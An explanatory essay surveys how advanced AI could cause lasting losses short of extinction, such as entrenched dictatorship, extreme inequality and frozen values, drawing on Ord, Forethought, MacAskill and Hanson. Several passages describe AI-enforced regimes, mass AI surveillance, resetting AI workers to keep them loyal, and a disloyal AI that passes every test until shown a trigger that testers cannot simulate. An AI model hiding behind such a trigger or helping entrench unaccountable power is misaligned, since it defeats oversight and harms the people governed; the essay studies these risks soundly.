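# Lasting losses short of extinction from advanced AI: democracy, equality, open inquiry and the risk of lock-in

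## What counts as a lasting loss short of extinction

Advanced artificial intelligence could leave humanity alive but permanently worse off. Writers on the subject worry about futures such as a government that nobody can remove, an economy in which most people have no bargaining power, and a culture that has stopped correcting its mistakes. Philosophers first discussed such outcomes as a type of existential risk, meaning a threat to humanity's whole future. Much of the recent discussion focuses instead on lock-in, which is roughly an event that settles some important feature of the world for a very long time.

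Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human, though definitions vary. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every domain. Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue the goals its designers or controllers intend. No one has fully solved this problem yet.

Three imagined cases illustrate lasting losses short of extinction. In the first, a ruling party wins an ordinary election, replaces its soldiers, police and tax officials with AI systems that obey only the party's leaders, and never again has to fear a mutiny, a strike or a lost vote. In the second, machines do nearly all paid work, and a century later the families that owned the machines at the start own almost everything, while everyone else lives on an allowance that the owners set. In the third, people are rich, healthy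 and content, and take their views of right and wrong from AI advisers that their grandparents trained to share the older generation's views. Dissent has stopped, although no law forbids it.

The cases can differ in how bad they are, how long they last and who could undo them. How bad each one is depends on details that the sketches leave out. The irremovable government might torture its critics, or it might ignore them and run excellent hospitals. The allowance might be generous. The contented society might by luck have settled on sound beliefs, although it would have no way of finding out. How long a loss lasts is a separate matter, since a vicious regime can fall within a decade and a mild injustice can last forever. Who could undo the damage also varies. The party's leaders could give up command of the machines, but almost nobody else could take it from them. The owners could share their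 wealth, but any who did so alone might fall behind the rest. Everyone in the contented society could start arguing again tomorrow, but no one wants to. Much of the disagreement over definitions is about whether a loss is locked in when somebody could reverse it but almost certainly won't.

### Existential catastrophe and dystopia

The older vocabulary comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who in 2013 defined an existential risk as one that threatens either the premature extinction of intelligent life that began on Earth or the "permanent and drastic destruction" of its potential for desirable development (quoted in Atoosa Kasirzadeh, *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, 2024). Bostrom sorted such risks into four classes, of which only the first, human extinction, requires that everyone die. In the second, permanent stagnation, humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity,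 the point at which people have invented all the major technologies. In flawed realisation, humanity reaches that point, but in a bad form that cannot be remedied. In subsequent ruination, it gets there with good prospects and later destroys them.

Toby Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, classified catastrophes by whether they leave a world without humans, a world without civilisation, or an "unrecoverable dystopia", in which civilisation is intact but stuck in a terrible form "with little or no value". In an interview with Andy Fitch, he gave the example of "a world in chains", where a totalitarian regime has gained global power and severely constrains people's lives.

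Ord further divided unrecoverable dystopias by who wants them. In an enforced dystopia, a small group wants the arrangement and imposes it on everyone else. The dystopia entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, gives Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* as the fictional model and North Korea as an arguable example confined to one country. In an undesired dystopia, nobody wants the arrangement, but people cannot coordinate to leave it. The entry borrows a toy example from the blogger Scott Alexander, in which one rule requires everyone to give themselves strong electric shocks for eight hours a day and another requires everyone to join in killing anyone who breaks either rule. Each person obeys because they expect the others to enforce the rules, so the system survives although everyone hates it. In a desired dystopia, people want the arrangement but are mistaken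 about its value. The entry's example, from Bostrom, is a dazzling civilisation of digital minds that turn out not to be conscious, so nobody is there to enjoy it.

The irremovable government fits the enforced type. The economy of owners and dependants could belong to the undesired type if competition punished every owner who tried to share. The contented society is only a candidate for the desired type, because calling it a dystopia means telling satisfied people that they have gone wrong.

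The EA Forum entry points out that what counts as a dystopia depends on a theory of what is valuable. If everyone lived for ever as the most privileged people in rich countries live today, most people would call it a triumph, but a classical utilitarian, who wants as much happiness as possible, might call it a dystopia because a far happier world had been possible. The broader term "value loss" means a lasting fall in how far the world realises the things people have reason to care about, whether or not anyone intended it. It still requires a judgement about what those things are, but it avoids some of this problem because it comes in degrees, and a loss can count without leaving the world worthless.

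Degrees matter because Bostrom and Ord both set a high bar. The research organisation Forethought argues that the bar leaves out losses worth avoiding. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) imagines governments that fear terrorists with advanced bioweapons and must decide whether to form a strong world government. Doing so would cut the risk of extinction this century from 1% to zero, but it would also fix in place more authoritarian control and less cultural diversity, which would make civilisation 5% less valuable at every later time. If the future without that government is worth 1 when humanity survives, then refusing has an expected value of 0.99 and accepting has one of 0.95. The article splits such a change into two parts:

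change in expected value = (P′ − P) × K + P′ × (K′ − K)

Here P is the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe, K is the value of the future if humanity avoids it, and the marked letters are the same quantities after the decision. The gain in safety adds 0.01 of value and the worse future removes 0.05, so the decision loses 0.04 overall. Someone who aimed only to minimise existential risk would still make that decision.

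Forethought's *Better Futures* series gives an example in which humanity has an 80% chance of surviving, and the future it gets if it survives is a tenth as good as the best feasible one. The expected value is 8% of the best. Guaranteeing survival would raise it to 10%, while guaranteeing the best future for the survivors would raise it to 80%, a gain 36 times as large. This result depends on the guess of a tenth. Someone who thinks that an ordinary prosperous future already achieves 90% of what matters would find that guaranteeing survival adds 18 points and perfecting the future only 8. The example therefore shows that losses short of extinction can matter a great deal without being nearly total, but not that they matter more than extinction.

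### Lock-in and persistent path-dependence

Ord used "lock-in" for a state in which key aspects of civilisation's future are "almost impossible to change". Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman rejected that definition in Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) because "impossible" always means impossible for someone. To apply the definition, one has to say whose abilities count and which options they have, which is hard when the relevant beings were built to dislike certain changes. The party's AI soldiers, for example, are physically able to lay down their weapons but never will, because their makers gave them no wish to. Under Ord's definition, it is unclear whether change is impossible in that case.

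Their replacement definition is based on what is likely rather than on what anyone is able to do. A feature of the world locks in at a certain time if its long-run outcome was notably uncertain beforehand and far fewer possibilities have a non-trivial probability afterwards. The probabilities are those of an imaginary observer who knows much more than any real person and has watched the histories of millions of similar civilisations, but who still treats things like the weather as random. This makes the concept precise, but because nobody can consult the observer, real people are left to argue about what the observer would conclude.

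Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman worry most about the lock-in of values. Under global value lock-in, all powerful actors hold values from a much smaller set than they might have held before, and it is very unlikely that any powerful actor will ever adopt values from outside that set. The definition covers only those with power, so millions of dissenters could live under value lock-in if they had no prospect of influence. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman also apply the term to episodes that end before civilisation does, provided that they last at least millions of years and substantially affect how good the long-run future is.

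The definition of lock-in covers good outcomes as well as bad ones. It includes human extinction, but also a wave of space settlement in which independent groups scatter so widely that they can never again coordinate, even though no group gains control of the others. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest that people may want to make basic human rights permanent, and that some stability may be necessary to keep bad values from becoming fixed later. They find it plausible that an institution could do good by resisting every source of change except a few that people endorse, such as democratic voting and moral reflection.

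They also admit that their definition puts two very different cases under the same heading, because both can reduce uncertainty about the future. In one, a ruler rashly imposes a personal best guess about the ideal society. In the other, a thoughtful society has reflected for centuries and is unlikely to change its mind, but remains willing to do so. The cases differ in whether anyone can still find an error and act on it, and most people would fear only the rash ruler.

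In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill finds the term "lock-in" awkward because it suggests a state from which there is no escape, whereas some of the central cases involve powerful people who could change course but don't. Defining lock-in as a state that persists with high probability works no better. A loose standard of persistence includes too much, while a strict one excludes a society stuck in an endless cycle of boom and bust. This definition also misses turning points, such as whether the United States or China comes to dominate the world after someone builds aligned superintelligence, which could shape the far future even if the dominant country's government changed many times afterwards.

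MacAskill prefers the term "persistent path-dependence", which has three conditions. The effect could easily not have occurred if history had gone differently. It can be expected to last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime, assuming that lifetime is long. And it changes, in a predictable direction, how good one should expect the future to be. He considers the definition in *AGI and Lock-in* the best available, but thinks lock-in is just a large amount of predictable path-dependence, with no sharp boundary. Usage remains unsettled, and Forethought's 2026 article went back to describing lock-in as entry into a state, or into the pull of a state, that civilisation is extremely unlikely ever to leave.

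For most purposes the differences between these definitions are small, and lock-in can mean an event after which far fewer long-run outcomes remain likely for some important feature of the world. The choice does matter for the irremovable government. Its leaders can always resign, so its rule is not locked in if that requires change to be impossible, but it probably is if change only has to be unlikely. The definition based on likelihood is more useful, because the people living under the government gain nothing from their leaders' ability to resign if the leaders never will.

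MacAskill's conditions also weaken the common view that extinction is unlike any other disaster because only its effects last. If humans died out while most other mammals survived, MacAskill thinks it more likely than not that another species would eventually build a civilisation. If none did, he gives a chance of around 50% that aliens would eventually settle this part of the cosmos. On these estimates, extinction would mostly change who occupies the region, and judging it a disaster for the very long run would require a view about which civilisations are better. The estimates are personal guesses about events hundreds of millions of years away, but the argument does not depend on them. Anyone who compares human civilisation with its possible replacements is already comparing futures by their quality, and so has little reason to refuse to compare a free human future with an unfree one.

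### Democracy, equality and open inquiry

Value loss could take many forms, but damage to democracy, equality and open inquiry deserves separate attention because all three help people notice and repair other losses.

Damage to democracy means that citizens lose the practical power to criticise, choose and replace those who govern them, even though elections may continue. Damage to equality means that differences in wealth, legal standing or bargaining power widen until some people can dictate the terms on which others live. Equality in this sense does not require everyone to have the same income. Open inquiry is the freedom and practical ability to question, test and change beliefs. A society can lose the ability while keeping the freedom, as the contented society did.

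People value democracy, equality and open inquiry for their own sake. Someone who has no vote, or who depends on someone else's goodwill, has a complaint even if the rulers are kind and provide generously. Many people would also think less of a pleasant life if it were spent among comfortable falsehoods. Someone who cares only about welfare will not accept these claims, but still has a reason to value the same institutions, because they correct errors.

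Ord told Fitch that humanity usually learns by trial and error: something goes wrong, people investigate the cause, and the sight of the damage builds the political will to change. For this to work, investigators need to be free to report what went wrong. People harmed by a policy need enough leverage to make others listen, for instance by withholding their work, and voters need to be able to remove a government that will not act. Without these conditions, an ordinary mistake can become a lasting one.

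Moral mistakes may be especially hard to correct without open debate. MacAskill argues that moral progress often depends on such debate, in which social pressure forces people to justify their views against opposing arguments. A dictator faces no such pressure and may never have to hear those arguments. Ord writes in *The precipice* (2020) that truth is only one of the things that help an idea spread, but that it counts for more where people encourage rigorous debate, so a culture of debate offers some protection against sliding into a dystopia that its inhabitants want.

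Democracy and open inquiry do not guarantee that a society will correct its mistakes. Majorities can vote for terrible policies, and falsehoods can do well in a free press. An autocrat with AI advisers could conceivably detect mistakes faster than any parliament. That would answer the part of the practical argument about information but not the part about motive, because an autocrat would have little reason to give up power even after learning that autocracy was the main mistake.

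### Sudden and gradual routes

A lasting loss can develop gradually. Ord wrote that he takes catastrophe in its usual sense, as "a single decisive event", and Kasirzadeh argues that this picture has dominated thinking about AI. She calls it the decisive hypothesis, in which an abrupt, large-scale event, typically caused by a superintelligence, kills everyone or causes an unrecoverable decline. She contrasts it with an accumulative hypothesis, in which many smaller disruptions build up and interact. They weaken the economy, political institutions and public trust until a further shock that a healthier society would have absorbed causes an irreversible collapse.

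Kasirzadeh's argument borrows from the study of complex systems such as power grids and financial markets. A small disturbance spreads along the connections between parts, feedback amplifies it, and past some threshold the whole system shifts abruptly. In politics, surveillance might create this feedback. A government watches its citizens more closely, they resist, and it responds with more surveillance, weakening democratic institutions. In the economy, the gains from automation go mainly to people who already have the resources to adapt, which increases inequality further. To show how these processes could combine, she imagines a 2040 in which fabricated media have made rational public debate nearly impossible, people censor themselves because someone might be watching, and automation has eliminated almost 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025.

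This is a thought experiment, and it cannot establish that the disruptions would reinforce one another instead of provoking a response. Kasirzadeh allows for partial recoveries and leaves others to work out where the thresholds lie. Without those thresholds, it is hard to tell a society approaching collapse from one going through a bad decade. Her accumulative route also ends in a collapse, while none of the imagined cases at the start of this section contains one. Gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence as AI replaces them in many separate roles, could in principle run its whole course while the economy grew and basic services kept working.

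### Long-lasting harm and permanent harm

In the introduction to *The Precipice*, Ord sets aside "new dark ages", however dreadful, because his subject is the permanent destruction of humanity's potential. Temporary and permanent losses call for different evidence. There are precedents for a long tyranny, but anyone who predicts one that will never end has to explain why whatever ended the earlier ones would fail this time. The distinction can still seem heartless, since a tyranny of two centuries is as good as permanent for someone born into it.

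*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) makes that requirement explicit. It is a failure-mode analysis, which traces how a harm could develop and which barriers would have to fail. It distinguishes human extinction, irreversible collapse of civilisation and permanent human disempowerment, and it treats duration and recoverability as separate properties, so a collapse could last for centuries and still be recoverable. It counts the disempowerment of a surviving population as permanent only if people have lost meaningful influence over civilisation's direction and will never have a realistic means of regaining it. Handing decisions to machines is not enough to meet this definition, because people who delegate may keep the right to revise the arrangement and the ability to replace the machines.

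Sienicki and Sienicki use two quantities to separate descriptions of the present from forecasts. H is how much effective influence people have at a given time, from 0 for none to 1 for strong influence. Q is the probability that people will keep or regain meaningful influence, given that a specified hazardous process is under way. They insist that neither a low H nor a low Q by itself proves that a permanent loss has occurred. Failure to recover by a particular date does not prove it either. Neither quantity has an agreed measure, so the notation cannot yield a risk estimate, but it helps readers avoid concluding that people will never regain influence just because they are losing it now.

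The drawback of this standard is that nobody can observe permanence, and a society that waited for proof might act too late. Ord made a similar point to Fitch, saying that where a single failure is final, people have to rely on the best available evidence and forward thinking, so they risk overreacting. The evidence has to come from the mechanisms themselves. For the irremovable government, the length of time it has already lasted would be fairly weak evidence. It would matter much more whether its machines could be turned against it, whether its leaders would die and quarrel over the succession, and whether rival states or new inventions could still upset its plans.

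## How AI could make a political order or a set of values last

Many emperors and dictators with enormous power would have liked to keep their societies unchanged for ever. In *Weak point in “most important century”* (2021), Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, asks why none of them managed it. Most of the reasons he gives are limits that technology might remove. Rulers die, one generation replaces another, and no government can monitor everything in its territory.

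Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in*, by Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, gives the fullest argument that AI could remove such limits. It makes three claims, all of which assume AGI. First, it will be possible to store a very detailed description of a set of values far into the future without losing any of it. Second, with enough investment, people could build AI-run institutions that pursue those values competently and faithfully until something outside stops them or the values themselves call for a stop. Third, such an institution could last for millions of years, and perhaps trillions, if those who hold most of the world's wealth and military strength jointly created it and armed it against outside threats. Its goals could be almost anything, such as keeping government democratic, enforcing a ban on certain weapons, ensuring that people revere a particular religion, or always doing what some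 group of people would have wanted.

This claim is about what would be feasible, not how likely anyone is to do it. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman accept that almost nobody may want an institution whose goal even its founders could never change. They also don't claim that such institutions would be feasible as soon as AGI arrived, because AI with the right stabilising features might take longer to develop. But their argument requires only AI of roughly human ability, not superintelligence.

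To them, storing values and preventing disruption "seem solid", but they are somewhat less certain that an AI would carry out those values faithfully. They know of no credible objection to total stability, but have no argument that rules out every way an AI's values could drift. They are most confident that a civilisation could remain stable for millions of years if it stayed on Earth, since it could simply stop changing. Leaving aside encounters with aliens, they think it more likely than not that a society could be stable for a trillion years, and consider the arguments strong enough to justify a probability of at least 20%. These figures are personal judgements that no experiment could check.

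### Storing values without losing anything

A written constitution preserves only what its writers thought to include. Nobody can work out what the people who wrote the Bible would have thought about the dilemmas that modern technology creates, because they recorded too little about their views. A stored mind could answer such questions. It might be a whole-brain emulation, a computer simulation of a particular person's brain detailed enough to think as that person did. Or it might be an AI that discussed many difficult cases with the founders and kept a huge amount of data about them, so that it could predict their opinions after their deaths. The ruling party with the AI army could then consult its founders' stored minds for a thousand years.

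Either kind of mind is a computer file, and files decay as stray radiation flips bits and hardware wears out. Digital error correction deals with this by storing information more than once. Suppose that each copy of a file independently has a 1% chance of becoming corrupted, and that a computer then restores whatever version most of the copies contain. With three copies, the majority is wrong only if exactly two fail, which can happen in three ways, or if all three fail:

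3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003

With three copies, the chance of error is about 3 in 10,000. With five copies, at least three have to fail, and the chance falls to about 1 in 100,000. With seven, it is about 1 in 3 million. Each extra pair of copies cuts the risk by a factor of about thirty, so a computer could perform thirty times as many operations at the same overall risk by adding two copies. In general, the number of copies has to grow only in proportion to the logarithm of the number of operations. For long files, more efficient codes can make the chance of error as small as anyone likes while multiplying the storage needed by only a small constant.

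A computer can protect data by storing several copies of each bit and resetting them to the majority value, but it has to keep doing this because the copies decay. In the EA Forum discussion of *AGI and Lock-in*, a commenter, Trammell, asked how much space it would take to keep a petabyte of data (a million gigabytes) intact for a billion years. Finnveden started from an error rate for ordinary computer memory of about 1.5 in 100 billion per bit per day. At that rate, a single unprotected bit has a 0.4% chance of lasting a billion years. If the computer keeps three copies of every bit and corrects them once a day, each bit is almost certain to survive, but the full petabyte would still pick up around a million errors. With five copies, there is about a 99.99% chance that all the data survives.

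Earthquakes and careless staff could still destroy a whole data centre, so Finnveden added four more sites. If each site had a 0.1% chance of losing its data each day and staff replaced lost data within a day, there would be about a 99.96% chance that at least one site held the data at every point over a billion years. This would take 25 times the original storage. Trammell wondered whether such a large overhead would put a civilisation at a disadvantage against less careful rivals. Finnveden replied that it would if every bit needed this protection, but that protecting a few crucial files, such as the minds of a few decision-makers, would take few resources. The estimate also assumes that a working civilisation supplies electricity and replaces old hardware for the whole billion years, so it cannot by itself show that the civilisation will last.

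All of these calculations assume that the copies fail independently. Suppose there is also a 1 in 1,000 chance that some common cause corrupts every copy in the same way. Five copies then fail about once in 1,000 times instead of once in 100,000, and a thousand copies would do no better than five. Keeping the copies far apart protects against shared physical causes such as a meteorite, but not against a flaw in the stored mind, which every perfect copy would share. Error correction ensures that a program runs as written, but a program running as written could still learn something that changes its goals. Every copy that learns the same thing may then change in the same way, and a vote among the copies would not detect the change.

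### Keeping AI systems faithful

To lock in its values, an institution would first need AI systems that are loyal to it. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman acknowledge that nobody has solved the alignment problem, but they argue that lock-in requires solving only an easier version of it. The systems need not be more capable than people. They also don't have to compete with unaligned AI, because a dominant institution could ban it, so developers could use slow and expensive methods, such as spending years studying how one system thinks. The AI's values also need not match the founders' exactly. A group that fears what its great-grandchildren will believe might prefer an AI that mostly shares its values and never has to hand over to a successor.

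AI systems that start out loyal to an institution might not stay loyal. Human values appear to be spread across many habits, intuitions and rules of thumb, which experience keeps adjusting. If AI systems are similar, anything a system learns on the job might occasionally shift its goals, which is called value drift. If the goals were instead kept in a separate file that learning never touched, the institution could protect them with error correction. Goals also depend on concepts whose meaning can change. An AI told to protect the nation's citizens would have to decide at some point whether a digital copy of a citizen counts as one, and its instructions might not cover the case.

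In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill describes how a dominant power could use AGI to enforce a constitution. The power would train an AGI to understand the constitution and aim to enforce it, then put that AGI in charge of the military and police, or build military and police robots that obey it. It would store copies of the original AGI in several places and reload the original from time to time to check that working systems still had their original goals. It could also restart the original to judge difficult cases. MacAskill compares this to a Supreme Court that could summon the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton and ask them what they meant.

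A restarted judge has had no time to drift, but it knows nothing about what has happened since its creation. Someone has to brief it, and after ten thousand years of change, the choice of what to include could decide the verdict. The institution could restart many copies, give them the evidence in different orders, let some of them advise on how to brief the others, and have them debate the answer. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think this would remove much of the arbitrariness, though perhaps not all of it. The drawback is that a restarted version can overrule the working systems without having learned anything they have learned about the values they serve.

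William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse suggest in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that a regime could keep its AI workforce loyal by taking a snapshot of a perfectly loyal model and repeatedly replacing its workers with fresh copies. This suits jobs that need little memory. An AI researcher that has to think about one topic for years cannot be reset so often, so supervisors that had spent much less time on the topic would have to approve each new idea or design, which would probably slow research. If AI systems can suffer or have interests of their own, constantly resetting and interrogating them might also be a moral catastrophe, although that would not deter an unscrupulous ruler.

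Votes among systems with slightly different backgrounds can remove drift that is effectively random, because the other systems can outvote one that has drifted. The institution could test for other kinds of drift in simulated emergencies, but Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman describe a loophole. Some inputs are hard to produce but easy to recognise, such as the two prime factors of a very large number. A disloyal system could behave perfectly until somebody showed it the factors, and the testers could never simulate this because they don't know the factors either. The institution could closely supervise systems whenever such an input appeared, or use tools that read an AI's internal computations to look for disloyal intentions. Such tools can so far explain only small parts of large AI systems in detail, and the argument relies on future AI to make most of the improvements.

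### What it costs to avoid unsettling ideas

Despite any precautions, some arguments or discoveries might lead well-informed versions of the AI to conclusions that less informed versions rejected. An institution that feared drift enough could refuse to look at them. It could train simple AI systems to recognise and block troublesome arguments, and choose a merely safe option in any dilemma that depended on them. It could also stop all philosophical inquiry by its own systems and, if it had the power, by everyone else. In the extreme case, it could stop technological progress so that no situation arose that its values did not already cover. With these options, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think it more likely than not that an institution could practically eliminate any internal source of drift it wanted to.

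The computer engineer Wei Dai raised a difficulty with this in the forum discussion. Dai imagined a civilisation that has locked in the goal of creating as much pleasure as possible. One of its AI systems finds a convincing argument that a new design would produce twice as much pleasure from the same resources. The design would produce something else, but all the civilisation's AI systems share the flaw in reasoning that makes the argument convincing, so every vote and every restarted judge would approve the design. Dai did not see how anyone could build a filter that reliably catches such arguments, since the filter's designers might have the same flaw.

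Finnveden answered that an institution could be unreasonably conservative. Most of its AI systems would do narrow jobs, a few would work on engineering, and none would work on anything resembling ethics or philosophy. He added that this seems like a bad idea. Dai also doubted that the institution could separate technology from philosophy, because deciding how to use a new technology safely often raises philosophical questions. Stopping technology too early could also shorten the institution's life, because complex life on Earth will probably die out in one to two billion years as the Sun changes. A civilisation that gave up new technology before it could travel between stars would die out too.

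Dai's broader complaint was that if lock-in could be achieved only by wasting 99% of what the universe could be worth, that loss would matter more than whether lock-in was feasible. It would deter anyone who wanted to preserve good values because they were good. It might not deter a ruling party whose main aim was to stay in office, since the party could give up philosophy and most invention and still have everything it wanted. Restricting thought and invention to secure lock-in would therefore require the least sacrifice from the people whose success would do the most damage. Such restrictions could preserve even an incoherent ideology by preventing anyone from examining it, but a society that values open inquiry would have to give up part of what it was trying to protect.

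### Preventing disruption from outside

The last step begins with an institution that already has uncontested military and economic dominance and wants to keep it; how it could reach that position is a separate question. Natural disasters would pose little threat to it. Asteroids and supervolcanoes endanger humanity worldwide mainly because the dust they throw up could block sunlight for years and kill crops. An AI civilisation could run on nuclear power or stored energy until the dust settled, and biological pandemics could not infect its hardware.

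People would be a more obvious threat, but they could not bring the institution down by refusing to work, because loyal AI systems would run the army, the power stations and the administration. To stop active resistance, the institution could in principle assign an AI to watch each person all the time. In 2022, renting computing power similar to or greater than that of a human brain cost about $10 an hour, or almost $90,000 a year for each person watched. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman expect cheaper computing and a much richer economy to make this affordable. They also doubt that a regime would need to watch everyone constantly. It might be enough to prevent people from building weapons of mass destruction, creating a rival power or leaving for unclaimed parts of space. Such a regime could even allow free speech, because its subjects' opinions would no longer threaten it.

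Alien civilisations are the main exception, since they might be stronger than the institution, but under the cited models first contact is billions of years away. Cybersecurity is a more immediate uncertainty, because a hack that would do only local damage in a divided world might do worldwide damage in one with a single centre of power.

An institution that could crush every armed revolt could still obey the result of an election, so preventing revolutions would not have to leave the population powerless. The methods that could keep a ruling party in power permanently could therefore also protect a democracy from coups. The outcome would depend on the instructions the founders gave the institution.

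### Long lives, designed successors and fixed beliefs

MacAskill describes several other ways an order could last, even without an AI-enforced constitution. Death has always limited how long a ruler's values could persist. If Stalin had been able to upload his mind in the 1950s, or train an AI to imitate him closely, he could have lived indefinitely and filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. Medicine might also extend rulers' biological lives. Long life would give rulers a selfish reason to make their power permanent, because they would be around to enjoy it. But it would not protect them from rivals, and Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman mention an analysis by Anders Sandberg suggesting that an end to ageing would keep the average dictator in power for only four more years.

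People who chose not to live for ever could pass on their values by designing their successors. MacAskill expects most future beings to be AI systems, whose preferences their makers can choose, and parents might eventually be able to choose their children's preferences too. He thinks that subjects in a world after AGI would be much more likely to support the regime sincerely, because someone would have designed them to, whereas fiction about dictatorship usually shows people who secretly hate the regime. A ruler who knew that nobody would ever rebel would not need surveillance or terror.

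The same technology could lock in a society's values even without a dictator. The physicist Max Planck suggested that science usually advances because older scientists die and a younger generation grows up with better ideas. If moral progress works the same way, it depends on children being free to disagree with their parents. Parents who designed their children to accept the morality of the day would end that source of progress, even if they only wanted their children to be good. The contented society that learned its morals from its grandparents' AI advisers would have reached the same result less directly.

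Adults might also make their own beliefs permanent. People can now change what they want only clumsily, through the company they keep, what they read, meditation or drugs. MacAskill imagines a religious zealot who chooses to become unshakeably certain of a faith, or a party member who proves loyalty by making it irrevocable. Social pressure could spread the practice well beyond extremists if people who refused to make their disgust at a condemned opinion permanent came to seem sympathetic to it. Some choices would also remove any motive to reverse them, as when a person decides to want to obey a teacher and to want to keep wanting that. The practice matters for the long-term future mainly when the people who adopt it also hold power for a very long time.

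### Fewer sources of disruption

MacAskill's other mechanisms would remove the shocks that have disrupted earlier attempts to control the future. New inventions have often undermined existing powers, but a civilisation that reached technological maturity would have no major inventions left to make. Well before then, AI forecasts could help rulers avoid the kinds of mistakes that have led others to lose power.

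A world government, or one country far stronger than the rest, would face no competition from a more successful neighbour that might attack it or inspire its citizens to want change. But MacAskill notes that even a world dictator might later give up power or think hard about what to do with it, though he considers both less likely than under a freer system.

A world with many powers could also become locked in if defence became much easier than attack. Castles and trenches once gave defenders an advantage, but new weapons always overcame it. MacAskill suggests that the advantage could become permanent in space if nobody can profitably invade a defended star system. Whoever held a system at the start could then keep it indefinitely, so the rule for dividing up the stars would greatly influence who held power afterwards. A first-come, first-served rule would give power to whoever was strongest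 when settlement began, while an auction would favour the richest. Settlement could also start early, because sending small spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way, and to other galaxies, at close to the speed of light would probably take only minutes or hours of the Sun's total energy output. Lock-in through defence is the most speculative of the mechanisms, since nobody knows whether attack or defence would be easier between the stars.

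Rival powers might also bind themselves through treaties that AI enforces. MacAskill and Moorhouse write that each side could verifiably build its automated army to obey the treaty, or both could accept a neutral "treaty bot" as the enforcer. Such a treaty could prevent a war that neither side wanted. But the parties could also make it permanent, and it would then bind them even if both came to regret it.

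The case for lasting stability can rest on either hegemony or strong defences. But it needs something to end the competition between powers, and critics have focused on this requirement.

### Whether anyone could dominate for long enough

The economist Robin Hanson, in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), responded to an earlier version of MacAskill's argument, from the book *What We Owe the Future*. Hanson denies that immortality leads to stable values or world domination. Firms, cities and nations can last indefinitely, but their values often change a great deal. Software can also last indefinitely, but programmers keep changing it and it "rots", becoming less useful and harder to maintain over time. He also finds it easy to imagine a world of immortals who compete with one another, with none dominating. In Hanson's view, MacAskill simply posits a power that somehow keeps its values stable,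 takes over the world and imposes its will for ever. The only scenario he thinks could even remotely produce such a power is one in which a single AI rapidly becomes more capable than all of humanity combined, which he considers unlikely.

*AGI and Lock-in* partly answers the part of this objection that concerns values. Its argument relies on resets, supervision and tests, which no city or nation has been able to apply to its members, and it does not treat immortality as sufficient. The comparison with software still has some force, because programs often stop working well when everything around them changes. To avoid the same problem, an institution would have to either stop the world from changing or keep adapting, which would bring back the risk of drift.

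The part of Hanson's objection about domination has received a weaker answer. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman assume a dominant institution and ask what it could do. When a commenter objected that competition among many powers might prevent lock-in, Finnveden agreed in the forum discussion that it could. He still saw a non-trivial probability of each of three outcomes, in which one institution comes to dominate, the rivals agree on a stable compromise, or each rival makes itself stable behind strong defences. He admitted that he believed this largely because the outcomes sounded plausible and he had heard no great argument for any particular alternative. Hanson's objection therefore does not refute the claim that lock-in is feasible, but it shows that forecasting lock-in would take much more work.

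Karnofsky's essay series *The Most Important Century* argued that AI could make this century the most important in history, partly because it might produce societies that stay stable for billions of years. He later named lock-in as one of the two weakest points in the series and called his main discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy". He thinks technology could greatly reduce most sources of change, but sees no particular reason it should end military competition. Competition might end anyway if whoever first automated research gained the equivalent of a several-century lead, if the major powers divided the galaxy by treaty, or if space settlements proved easy to defend.

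Karnofsky also points out that continued competition would not necessarily keep the future open. It might favour the most ambitious, hard-working and aggressive beings until they filled the galaxy, a predictable result that nobody had chosen. He contrasts this with deliberate lock-in and with a future of "true dynamism", which people might have to protect by enforcing some diversity and even randomness. Hanson also expects competition to make values converge in the long run, but he worries more about attempts to restrain it. He argues that any central body strong enough to do so would make values converge much faster.

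Karnofsky argues that time may favour lock-in, because a society that rejects it can change its mind later, while a few years under a government that wants it could be enough to make it permanent. If a society has a 0.1% chance of entering a locked-in state each year, its chance of avoiding one for 5,000 years is below 1%. This reasoning fails if the annual chance keeps falling towards zero, as it might in a society that became steadily better at preventing lock-in. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman reply that a society that had made such states permanently unlikely would already have stabilised something important about itself. That is true under their definition, but few people would fear lock-in that took the form of a permanent safeguard against tyranny.

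### The dependence on alignment

The argument for lock-in assumes that people can give AI systems lasting goals and restart them at will, but many people who worry about advanced AI doubt that anyone will manage to align it. The philosopher Michael Plant pointed out this tension in the forum discussion. Finnveden replied that even pessimists usually think the problem is solvable in principle. He quoted Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known pessimists, who has written that a textbook from a hundred years in the future would probably let people build an aligned superintelligence in six months. Yudkowsky fears that people will have to succeed at the first attempt, without such knowledge to rely on.

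If people kept building more capable and more numerous AI systems without solving alignment, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think the more likely result would be a world ruled by misaligned AI, not a return to ordinary politics with its coups, elections and changes of mind. The loss of human control could be just as permanent, although no human group would have chosen the values that prevailed.

In an intermediate case, developers might learn to make AI that stays loyal under familiar conditions but not under very strange ones. *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (Hanson, 2025), a review of a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, summarises one of their central arguments as the claim that knowing how training shaped a mind reveals little about what it will want outside that training. If this claim is right, an institution meant to last a million years would have a serious problem. Unless it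 kept the world from changing, nearly everything it met would lie outside the training of its first AI systems. Partial success at alignment might therefore produce regimes that survive for generations and then fail unpredictably, which would be little comfort to anyone living under one.

### Whether reflection would make values converge

Values might also fail to lock in if there are objective moral truths that careful thinkers tend to discover, because institutions that began with very different values could then end up behaving in much the same way. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman concede that their claim would then be false for institutions that take philosophy seriously. People could still make a wide range of values last, but only in institutions that refused to pursue some questions, which the three hope few would do.

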